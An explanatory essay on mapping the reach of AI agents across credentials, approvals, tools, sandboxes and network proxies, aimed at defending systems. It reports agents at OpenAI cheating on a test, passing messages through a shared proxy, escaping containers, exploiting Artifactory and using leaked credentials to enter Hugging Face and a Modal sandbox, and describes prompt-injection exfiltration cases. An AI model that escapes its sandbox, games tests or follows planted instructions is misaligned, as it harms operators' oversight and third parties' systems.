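A metadata service is an internal address where a program on a cloud machine can request information about that machine, including a short-lived token for its identity. Microsoft calls its version a managed identity and recommends it because developers don't have to store a secret. This is good advice, but on many systems any program on the machine can request the token, including commands the agent runs. If the sandbox's machine has an identity that can read the company's backups, the agent can reach them even though nobody gave it a credential. Adding the metadata service, the token and the backups to the map increases the agent's reach from 11 parts to 14.

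### One parent for many agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity but not its own credentials. Each identity comes from a parent object called a blueprint, which holds the credentials and requests tokens for its agents. In Microsoft's example, a company has one "Sales Assistant" blueprint and five agents, one each for North America, South America, large companies, small and medium businesses, and startups.

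This arrangement helps the audit record because the five agents appear under separate identities. It also lets an administrator disable all five at once by disabling the blueprint. But whoever holds the blueprint's credential can request tokens for any of the five. If the North America agent's runtime contains that credential, the agent can reach everything the other four can, and a map that shows only five separate agents would leave this out. The map should therefore show the blueprint and its credential in their own boxes.

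Permissions can spread the same way. When an administrator grants the blueprint an inheritable permission, Microsoft's system gives it to every agent made from that blueprint in the administrator's organization. Blueprints can also create more agents. According to the security company Semperis, every blueprint has this power by default and administrators can't currently revoke it. In the take-grant model, this is a create rule, and the safe way to handle it is to count all future agents as part of the blueprint.

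Microsoft advises companies not to reuse credentials across unrelated blueprints, and to use separate credentials for development, testing and production. A software vendor can publish one blueprint for many customers to add to their own systems. Each resulting agent identity works only inside one customer's system, but the vendor's blueprint is the parent of them all, so customers depend on how well the vendor protects the blueprint's credentials.

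### The Salesloft Drift theft

A theft in August 2025 showed how far that kind of dependence can extend. Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many of the businesses using it had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift's systems held OAuth tokens for these connections. OAuth is a standard that lets one application use another on someone's behalf without a password.

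Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report Google's investigation of an attacker who used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thefts ran from August 8 or earlier until at least August 18, and the attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys. Because the tokens were valid, the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

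The route had begun months earlier. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm it hired. Between March and June 2025 the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft had kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so the security of its cloud depended on GitHub. As a chain of arrows, the route was:

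GitHub account → Drift's cloud → customers' tokens → Salesforce data → credentials in that data

The internet company Cloudflare (2025) was one of hundreds of victims. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12, and on August 17 copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23. Its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which are credentials for programs. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send secrets, but some paste them into support requests. The company replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

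Much of the damage was possible because the tokens still worked when copied. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, but the attacker used the tokens successfully from others. A rule in each customer's Salesforce account that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the attacker, at least one outside Drift's cloud. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions. The attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts, but there the tokens' scope limited the theft. Larsen and colleagues write that they could not have opened other accounts at the same companies.

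Who could cancel the credentials also mattered. Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens by changing keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

SpecterOps points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, though connecting it had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud. A customer can't inspect a vendor's GitHub account, but it can show the vendor on its map as a component that holds its token, and assume that anyone who gets into the vendor's systems can use that token.

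### Approvals that end before the action

Revoking a credential stops later requests only if something checks the credential when each request arrives. Agents often get approval early in a task and act on it much later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had acknowledged and fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one of these, the product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it.

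Santos-Grueiro then gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while it was still approved and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Each cell shows how many runs ended in an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
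| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's filters refused some of the tasks. The first column partly reflects the design of the test, since in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal the agent had no way to discover the change. But in the 14 cases where the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools, GPT made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet 9. GPT, Sonnet and Fable almost always obeyed a notice of a change, but differed in how often they checked for one. With the status tool, GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Fable in 13 of 27 and Sonnet in 12 of 36.

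In a further test, similar to the bug-fixing agent's job, GPT, Sonnet and Fable fixed bugs and published the results, and the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. When the release service checked only that the code was the right version, all 12 runs still published to production. When it also checked the permission, none did, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a staging area instead, which the instructions allowed.

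Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. One complete approval must also satisfy every condition. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket, which has since moved to version 8. The owner gave approval 4 for version 8, then revoked it. A program that asks whether any approval is live, and separately whether any approval covers version 8, gets a yes to both questions, even though no live approval covers the change. If $J$ is an approval and $s$ a condition, the correct rule and the faulty one differ only in their order:

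$$\exists J\,\forall s:\ J \text{ meets } s \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \forall s\,\exists J:\ J \text{ meets } s$$

The check is harder when approvals and data are on different services, because a revocation takes time to pass between them. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact change. The reservation can still work after a revocation, but no later than $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after its issue, where $\tau$ is its lifetime and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in either service's clock. On a trust map, an arrow that depends on approval should be labeled with when the check happens and how long an old approval can still work.

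### Standards for agent identity

No finished standard yet covers agent identity as a whole. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. According to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate agent identification and related controls. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

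In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose combining existing standards, including OAuth, instead of inventing a new protocol. They work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. According to API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, the draft rejects fixed API keys as a form of agent identity and uses token exchange for delegation. By September 2026, an IETF working group on the identities of programs had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

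Commercial agent identity systems identify agents differently in their tokens. Auth0 uses the `act` field, while Microsoft uses its standard field for applications and a separate numeric code. Anyone mapping an agent system therefore has to find out, for each service, which field identifies the agent and whether the service logs it.

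## Tools and the effects they set off

The bug-fixing agent needs software packages before it can run the company's tests, so it asks to run an install command. Maria reads the command and approves it. The package manager then downloads code, writes files and may run setup scripts that came with the project or its packages. The approval lists only the command, not these effects. A box marked "install packages" on a trust map also leaves out most of what the tool does.

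*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared approval records from coding agents with what the approved commands did. The paper uses "agent approval laundering" to mean a record that names a command correctly but omits one of its effects.

### Two approvals that left something out

In one case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval prompt showed the exact command. When the command ran, the package manager also started the project's post-install script, which called a program that sets up Git hooks, scripts that the version-control system Git runs automatically at moments such as saving a change. The installation also wrote files to the project folder. Zhang and colleagues coded the approval as covering one effect (starting a process) and the run as having two (starting a process and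 changing files).

Anyone who knows package managers would expect an install to write files, but the second case is harder to foresee. Two other coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each called a named documentation tool over MCP. The approval covered the use of an MCP tool, but the call also contacted a remote server. Some MCP tools run entirely on the user's machine, so knowing that an agent will call an MCP tool isn't enough to tell whether data will leave the machine. A 123-byte configuration file in the project showed that it would, and someone could have read that file before approving the call.

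A tool's entry on a map therefore needs at least four things besides its name. For the bug-fixing agent, two entries might look like this:

| What to record | Package install | Documentation search |
|---|---|---|
| The process it runs as | The package manager and any scripts it starts, under the sandbox's account | The agent's MCP client, under Maria's account |
| Its configuration | The package proxy's address, and whether setup scripts may run | The server's address and the type of connection |
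| The services behind it | The package proxy and the public internet | The documentation company's server |
| The files that decide what it does | The project's package list and setup scripts | The MCP configuration file |

The last row often adds the most to an agent's reach, because the agent may be able to edit those files. If Maria permanently approves the command that runs the tests, and the agent can rewrite the test script, she has in effect approved any command the agent puts there. People outside the system can also change a tool. Acharya and Gupta list attacks in which the maker of an MCP tool alters its description or behaviour after the user has approved it, so each entry should also include the tool's version.

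### Why identical records defeat any policy

Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes: starting a process, changing a file, changing the environment (settings that later commands inherit), using the network, using a container and using an MCP capability. They then ask what a policy can achieve using only the approval record.

One experiment used two small projects in which the agent would run the same command, `npm run build`. In the first, the build script writes a file. In the second, it writes the file and then sends a network request. The intended policy allows process and file effects but forbids network use, so the correct decision is "allow" for the first project and "deny" for the second. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell the two projects apart.

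Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be everything the policy can see in the two cases, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the correct decisions. If $I_1 = I_2$, the policy must give each answer with the same probability in both cases. Call these probabilities $\mu$. Since $q_1$ and $q_2$ are different answers,

$$\mu(q_1) + \mu(q_2) \le 1$$

and the policy can't be certain to get both right. A policy that tosses a coin gets each right half the time. One that always allows gets the first right and the second wrong.

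The proof means that even a more careful person or a more capable model can't fix the problem by studying the same record. The reviewer needs more information, such as the text of the build script. Without it, the reviewer can assume every effect the command could have, ask again when the effect is about to happen, refuse, or run the command somewhere that contains the damage. Someone who draws an arrow on the map for everything a tool might do is choosing the first option.

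### How much the records omitted

Zhang and colleagues checked 111 approval records at three levels of information. The first level includes only the effects listed in the record. The second adds what that kind of command generally does, and the third adds what a program could work out from scripts and settings available before the approval. The table shows, for each level, how many records still omitted an effect that occurred.

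| Source of the records | Records | Listed effects only | Plus the command's meaning | Plus scripts and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built tests | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared tests run in five agent products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The total of 40 depends on how many tests of each type the researchers included, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. The row for real projects is more informative, though small. Nearly every record in that row omitted something. General knowledge of the command was enough to fill in most of the omissions, and the two that remained were calls to the documentation tool.

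Only 8 of the 40 gaps came with evidence that someone had approved the command, and none passed the researchers' full test for tying an approval to the exact files and run that followed, so the gaps should not be counted as 40 proven security failures.

### The cost of asking again

A program that reads the scripts could warn the user before the command runs. Zhang and colleagues recorded such a program's predictions for 18 workflows from projects it had not seen, then ran the workflows. One failed during setup. On the other 17, the program predicted an average of 92.6% of the effects that occurred (its recall), compared with 77.0% for predictions based on the command alone. On average, 94.1% of the effects it predicted occurred (its precision), the same as for the command alone. The number of undisclosed effects fell from 10 to 3, all of them file changes.

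But the policy built on these predictions required another approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In 9 of the 17 that ran, the only effects were ones the command alone would have suggested. The policy requires approval whenever it finds a mechanism that can start further code, such as a setup script, even if it predicts no additional effect. Nine of the workflows were controls, chosen as negative or low-risk cases, and the policy required approval for 8 of them. A stricter rule, which requires approval only when the program predicts an additional effect or raises a warning, cut the requests to 7 of 18. But it required no approval in 2 of the 7 cases where the command alone did not reveal an effect. The researchers tried this rule afterwards on the same data, so it could perform worse on new projects.

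Extra approval requests are useful only if people read them carefully, and one study suggests they often don't. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of blog entries on AI security, describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a program reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026. The study comes from the company that sells the product, but the testers' refusal rate is so low that sending people 17 requests instead of 7 is unlikely to help much. A map should therefore keep the arrow behind an approval prompt, as it should for the finance clerk who could refuse but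 never has.

It makes more sense to give the predictions to a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the two `npm run build` projects, and the rule correctly allowed the first and blocked the second. When they rewrote the second project's script in five ways, the rule blocked three versions but wrongly allowed two, because the program had failed to predict the network request. Prediction is useful for drawing the map, but it can't be relied on to block requests. A sandbox firewall that blocked outside addresses would stop such a request however the script was written.

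### When the approved command runs and something else happens

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, uses the same term more broadly, for any case in which an agent product acts beyond what the user approved without asking again. In one test, similar to the bug-fixing agent's work, the user has approved one exact Git command, which commits changes with the message "wip". The project has a Git hook that adds every changed file before each commit, including scratch notes the user didn't mean to include. The commit included the notes in 9 of 20 runs, and in 8 of those 9 the agent had issued the approved command word for word.

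Wang ran seven such tests on Claude Code, then checked what would have happened with an added safeguard, a signed token that ties each approval to a particular agent, session, tool and expiry time.

| What went beyond the approval | Runs | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file that the approval didn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A Git hook added a file to an approved save | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
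| An approval from an earlier session still worked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A second agent used the first agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The agent used a different tool for the same purpose | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| The tool's description didn't mention the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token protects against requests from the wrong agent or session, because the service can compare each request with the approval. It offers almost no protection when the request matches the approval but the effect goes further. Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't help either, because the hook was already there when the user approved the command. Somebody would have to inspect the hooks and scripts at the time of approval, as Zhang and colleagues' program does. Even that program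 would miss the scratch notes, because the six-class scheme classifies a save as a "file" effect whether or not it includes them.

Wang's test shows why a map should record the process that runs as well as the command. When an agent types `cat`, the system searches a list of folders in order for a program of that name. Wang put a different program called `cat` in an earlier folder, and it secretly wrote to a file whenever the agent used it to read one. In one run, the model decided not to write to the file because its approval covered only reading, but its read command had already made the change.

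These rates describe one product and one model in environments that Wang set up to produce the problem. Wang also simulated the earlier session. The results identify gaps in the product's checks but don't measure how often users run into them. The safeguard also had a gap, because the prototype kept the token's signing key in a file that the agent's account could read. A map of the system would need an arrow from the agent to that key.

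### Declared permissions for MCP servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's access. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to these servers. Each server comes with a manifest listing the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making network connections. The user then fills in details such as which folder or web address it can access. The server runs in a container that blocks everything else.

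Bühler and colleagues had language models read the code of 296 popular servers and write manifests of the capabilities each one needs. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and keys), 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply, but of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as correct, which is the source of the paper's 80.9% accuracy figure. On 48 servers, the generated manifests agreed with handwritten ones on 96.5% of individual capabilities, and 28 matched completely. Most of the differences were capabilities that the models had left out. This is the safer error when a manifest is enforced, because the server stops working until someone adds the capability, but on a map used only for review it would hide a route.

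The container stopped nine attacks in tests with malicious servers. One came from a maps server that had been altered to send its requests to an address that wasn't on the permitted list. The container added up to about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

Enforcing declared permissions couldn't stop attacks that stayed within them. One server only told the time, but its description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool. The time server needed no extra access, and the payment tool acted within its own permissions. The container also downloads and installs the server's package before the network restrictions take effect, so any setup script in the package could run with open network access. The map should therefore use separate arrows for installation and normal use.

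### Safe tools in a dangerous combination

The time server and the payment tool did harm only together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known combination of this kind. An agent with access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out can be tricked into handing over the data. As a rule of the kind used in attack graphs:

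$$\text{leak} \leftarrow \text{private data} \wedge \text{untrusted text} \wedge \text{outward channel}$$

A single tool can give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read private repositories, read public bug reports and publish proposed code changes. The bug-fixing agent also has all three capabilities, since it can read the company's code, read strangers' bug reports and send requests out through the browser and the package proxy. Each of these connections is reasonable for the agent's job.

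The rule applies only when all three conditions hold, so removing one is enough. Willison recommends removing the outward channel, which is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent useless. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode takes this approach. It limits outgoing requests but doesn't try to keep malicious text out.

Channels that can carry data out are easy to miss, though. To keep an attacker from having Claude put private data into a new web address, Anthropic let its Claude chat app open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or an already opened page had linked to. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude revealed the user's name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow links on pages it has opened. The agent Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses,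 but these included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have it send files to the attacker's account there. An arrow to a permitted service should therefore cover every account on that service, unless something restricts which accounts the agent can use.

The models' growing resistance to planted instructions also makes leaks less likely. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that might still work. The instructions for a software package tell developers to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals data. The agent would see only an ordinary setup command, because the harmful code is in what the command fetches.

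### Rules over a graph of agents and tools

An attacker who wants to delete files or open a door, rather than leak data, needs only untrusted text and a tool that can do it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tries to stop such combinations with mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules decide what is allowed, whatever an individual agent tries to do. SEAgent builds a graph as the agents work, adding an arrow whenever information passes between a user, agent, tool or database. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is private and whether that output is trustworthy. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

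Before each tool call, SEAgent looks for forbidden routes, which can pass through any number of other parts. The researchers used four rules.

| Start of the route | End of the route that SEAgent blocks |
|---|---|
| A tool that returns unvetted text from outside | A tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity |
| A tool that returns highly sensitive personal data | The email-sending tool |
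| A database with unvetted content | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An agent from an unverified source | Any tool above low sensitivity |

In one example, a household installs a web-search agent from an unverified source. The agent has no access to the front door, but it has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open it. The lock agent is trusted and has permission to open the door, so checking only that agent's permissions would not stop the request. SEAgent detects a route from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and the fourth rule blocks it.

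On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent. That result depends on correct labels and on rules that cover the route an attack takes. SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, and the second rule covers only email. If an agent put personal data into a web address and opened it with a tool labelled as reading, it might not break any of the four rules. An administrator could add a rule for that route, but only after thinking of it.

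Ji and colleagues measured lost function by the percentage of correct tool calls on ordinary tasks from a test called API-Bank. In the first version, each task was a single request. In the second, the agent also needed information from earlier in a conversation, which SEAgent supplied through its memory module.

| Tools needed | Single request: unprotected | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: unprotected | Conversation: SEAgent |
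|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

Ji and colleagues see no noticeable loss of usability, and SEAgent does slightly better on most rows. But in conversations that needed two tools, it lost about a third of the correct calls. The drop was smaller on single requests that needed two tools, and wrongful blocking doesn't explain it, since SEAgent raised no false alarms on those tasks. The memory module is a plausible cause of the larger drop in conversations. SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's context after each request, because an earlier web search could otherwise block an unrelated later action. The module then has to select the earlier information that the next request needs and restore its arrows in the graph. The rules' effect on usability for groups of agents is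 unknown, because the researchers switched them off in those tests.

SEAgent raised false alarms in 5.13% of single requests that needed three or more tools. In these two tasks, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let a stranger's text lead to changes in someone's health records. It would be better here to have SEAgent ask the user instead of blocking, though this brings back the problem of people who approve almost everything.

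## Runtimes and network paths

On the bug-fixing map, the sandbox has two arrows, one to the package proxy and one to the log store. Real sandboxes usually have more, because a runtime needs a machine to run on and often several supporting services, and an agent may be able to affect or learn from each of them.

### What a runtime shares

| Shared part | What it is | What an agent could reach through it |
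|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices | The host, and every other runtime that uses the same kernel |
| Host | The machine the runtime is on | Details that identify its owner, such as system names and hardware |
| Mounted files | Folders on the host that the runtime can open | Any person or program that later uses those files |
| Metadata service | The internal address that issues tokens on cloud machines | Everything the machine's identity can open |
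| Name lookup | The service that turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address | Name servers on the public internet |
| Neighbouring services | Databases, proxies and other programs on the same network | Their data and their own connections |

Mounted files can give an agent a way around a strong sandbox. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can write from its sandbox to a project folder on Maria's laptop. If it edits a script there and Maria later runs that script outside the sandbox, the agent's changes run with all of Maria's access.

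Name lookup is easy to forget because it happens before a program opens its main connection. The machine asks a name server for the address, and if that server doesn't have the answer, it asks others on the public internet. A sandbox that can look up outside names can therefore send out a small amount of information in its lookups. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found this route in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Amazon had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but it still allowed public lookups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Amazon at first called this intended behaviour and changed its documentation instead of the service. Amazon later closed the route, as BeyondTrust noted in April 2026.

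An agent can also learn a lot from a runtime's settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the sandbox's only outside connections were internal proxies to language models. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that OpenClaw identified the institute from domain names in network settings and certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the name-lookup settings. One request to an internal service returned the names of over a thousand models the institute had fine-tuned, which gave the agent a rough history of the institute's research. A map of this sandbox therefore needs return arrows from the settings files, the certificates and the internal service.

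### Containers, small virtual machines and separate hosts

A container is a group of programs that the host's kernel keeps apart from everything else on the machine. The programs still call that kernel directly, which is why Google Cloud warned that "Traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes". Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that a container blocks its programs from using some of the kernel's functions but leaves others open. A flaw in one of the open functions can give an agent control of the whole machine, including its other containers.

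Agents at OpenAI escaped a container on July 19, 2026, about a week after they had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they noticed that the kernel they were running on had a publicly known flaw and used it to take full control of the host. They then moved on to other machines.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, runs the machine using isolation features in the processor. Ordinary virtual machines start slowly, so developers have made stripped-down versions called micro-VMs. The best known, Amazon's Firecracker, starts in a few hundred milliseconds or less, fast enough to give every job its own machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a micro-VM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that the agent can't reach the host's kernel without first breaking out of the monitor. A middle option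 is gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host.

| Runtime | Kernel that the agent's code calls | What would need a flaw for the code to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's | gVisor, and then usually the host's kernel |
| Micro-VM | Its own | The virtual machine monitor |
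| Separate host | Its own, on its own hardware | Another machine that the code can contact over the network |

Some products are harder to rank. *SideKernel* leaves open whether the sandbox built into macOS is weaker than a micro-VM, because sandboxed code shares the host's kernel but that kernel also enforces a detailed policy on it.

Runtimes lower in the table have fewer connections to the host, but they may have just as many to the network. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* therefore rates a sandbox separately on the tools it allows, its isolation from the host and its isolation from the network. If a company moves the bug-fixing agent from a container to a separate computer and connects that computer to the same package proxy, the agent can still reach the public internet in the same number of steps.

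Micro-VMs can make the network easier to map, though. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system built on Firecracker in which the host chooses which channels each virtual machine gets, so the map needs one arrow for each channel. The system also keeps real credentials out of the virtual machine. The agent's code holds a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. The agent can still use the credential at that address, but it has no copy to use elsewhere. The proxy holds the credential, so it needs its own box on the map.

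### How a package proxy works

When the bug-fixing agent needs a package for its tests, the installation goes like this:

1. The package manager in the sandbox asks the proxy for a package. Its settings give the proxy's address in place of the public registry's.
2. The proxy checks whether the sandbox may use it and whether it already has a copy.
3. If it has no copy, the proxy opens its own connection to the public registry and downloads the package.
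4. The proxy stores the package and sends it to the sandbox.
5. The next machine that asks for the package gets the stored copy.

In step 3, the proxy is a deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It uses its own internet access to act on a request that the agent wrote. The sandbox never contacts the registry and has no internet access of its own, but the agent has access through the proxy because it can choose what the proxy requests and read what comes back. The company's firewall doesn't block this, since it permits connections from the sandbox to the proxy and from the proxy to the internet.

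How much the agent can do this way depends on which requests the proxy will pass on.

| Connection | Example | Who opens it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sandbox to package proxy | The sandbox | A network path |
| Relayed | Sandbox to package registry | The proxy, as its makers intended | A network path from the proxy, and an ordinary request |
| Relayed through a flaw | Sandbox to any other website | The proxy, against its makers' intentions | A network path from the proxy, and a flaw in its software |

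A firewall rule that applies only to the sandbox can block its direct connection, but not connections further along the path. The connections in the last two rows may also use the same cable and the same firewall rule. The proxy's software separates them, and it is supposed to forward package requests and refuse everything else. A map could show the difference with a solid arrow from the proxy to the registry and a dashed arrow from the proxy to the rest of the internet.

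The map also needs arrows from the proxy back to every machine that installs packages from it, because those machines run what it sends them. In July 2026, an agent at OpenAI stored its own file in the company's proxy under the name of a trusted container image. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### The diagram OpenAI intended

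The Hugging Face incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

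There are three main accounts. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs, and OpenAI investigated its own systems. The third account is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. It doesn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so what follows about the company's network controls relies mostly on OpenAI's own account.

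OpenAI gave each agent a container with a command line and other ordinary tools, and controlled the container's network access separately. For packages, the containers used an internal copy of Artifactory, a package proxy made by the company JFrog. The intended diagram was simple:

agent → sandbox → package proxy → package registries

Some sandboxes could also use WebCache, an internal service that fetched internet content under central controls. The diagram had no arrows between different agents' sandboxes, because most agents were supposed to work alone.

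The first overlooked connection was between the sandboxes. OpenAI had given many of them the same Artifactory credential, which let them store files as well as fetch them. The agents used it to leave each other messages, without exploiting any flaw. A diagram with an arrow from each sandbox that had the credential to a box representing it would have shown that those sandboxes shared a data store.

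On June 26, agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to give themselves an administrator's credential. OpenAI had assumed that a credential for ordinary use of the proxy couldn't be used to take control of it. After the agents' traffic crashed the proxy on July 4, the company rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the requests that the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

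After the repair, the rebuilt proxy still accepted some requests that had no credential, and it still had internet access. Just after midnight GMT on July 8, agents used it to open a public bug-tracking site.

### Refused at the firewall

On July 9, an agent got full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited a flaw in the Artifactory proxy to make it send the requests instead, and they succeeded.

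The firewall worked on the connection it covered, but it was wrong to assume that blocking outbound connections from the sandbox's machine also kept the agent off the internet. Stronger sandbox isolation wouldn't have helped either. Agents had already reached the internet through the proxy the day before, in a round of tests where none of them is known to have broken out of a sandbox.

Once outside, the agents looked for anything that would help with ExploitGym. OpenAI describes the break-in that followed as an attempt to steal answers, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

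Their next step didn't require a software flaw. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14, all with permission to write to the site, but Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones. The difference hardly affects the map, because one was enough to upload a dataset. OpenAI's list of the credentials it had issued couldn't have included these. The bug-fixing map has the same gap, since it shows no arrows leading out of the public internet. It should have at least one, to every account whose credentials someone has left in public.

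### A second sandbox

The agents also gained access to another runtime. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym, on Modal's platform and had put the application online without a login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that the application allowed "anyone on the internet" to run code in the customer's sandboxes. Modal's isolation between customers worked, so the agents didn't get from this customer's container to anyone else's.

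From July 9, agents had full control of that container and could run commands in it. It gave them freer internet access than the proxy did, and they used it as a base for the rest of the operation. OpenAI's restrictions on its own sandboxes did not apply there. The assumption that an agent's code runs only in the runtime its operator provides was false. On a map, any outside service that runs code for strangers counts as a possible second sandbox for an agent that can contact it.

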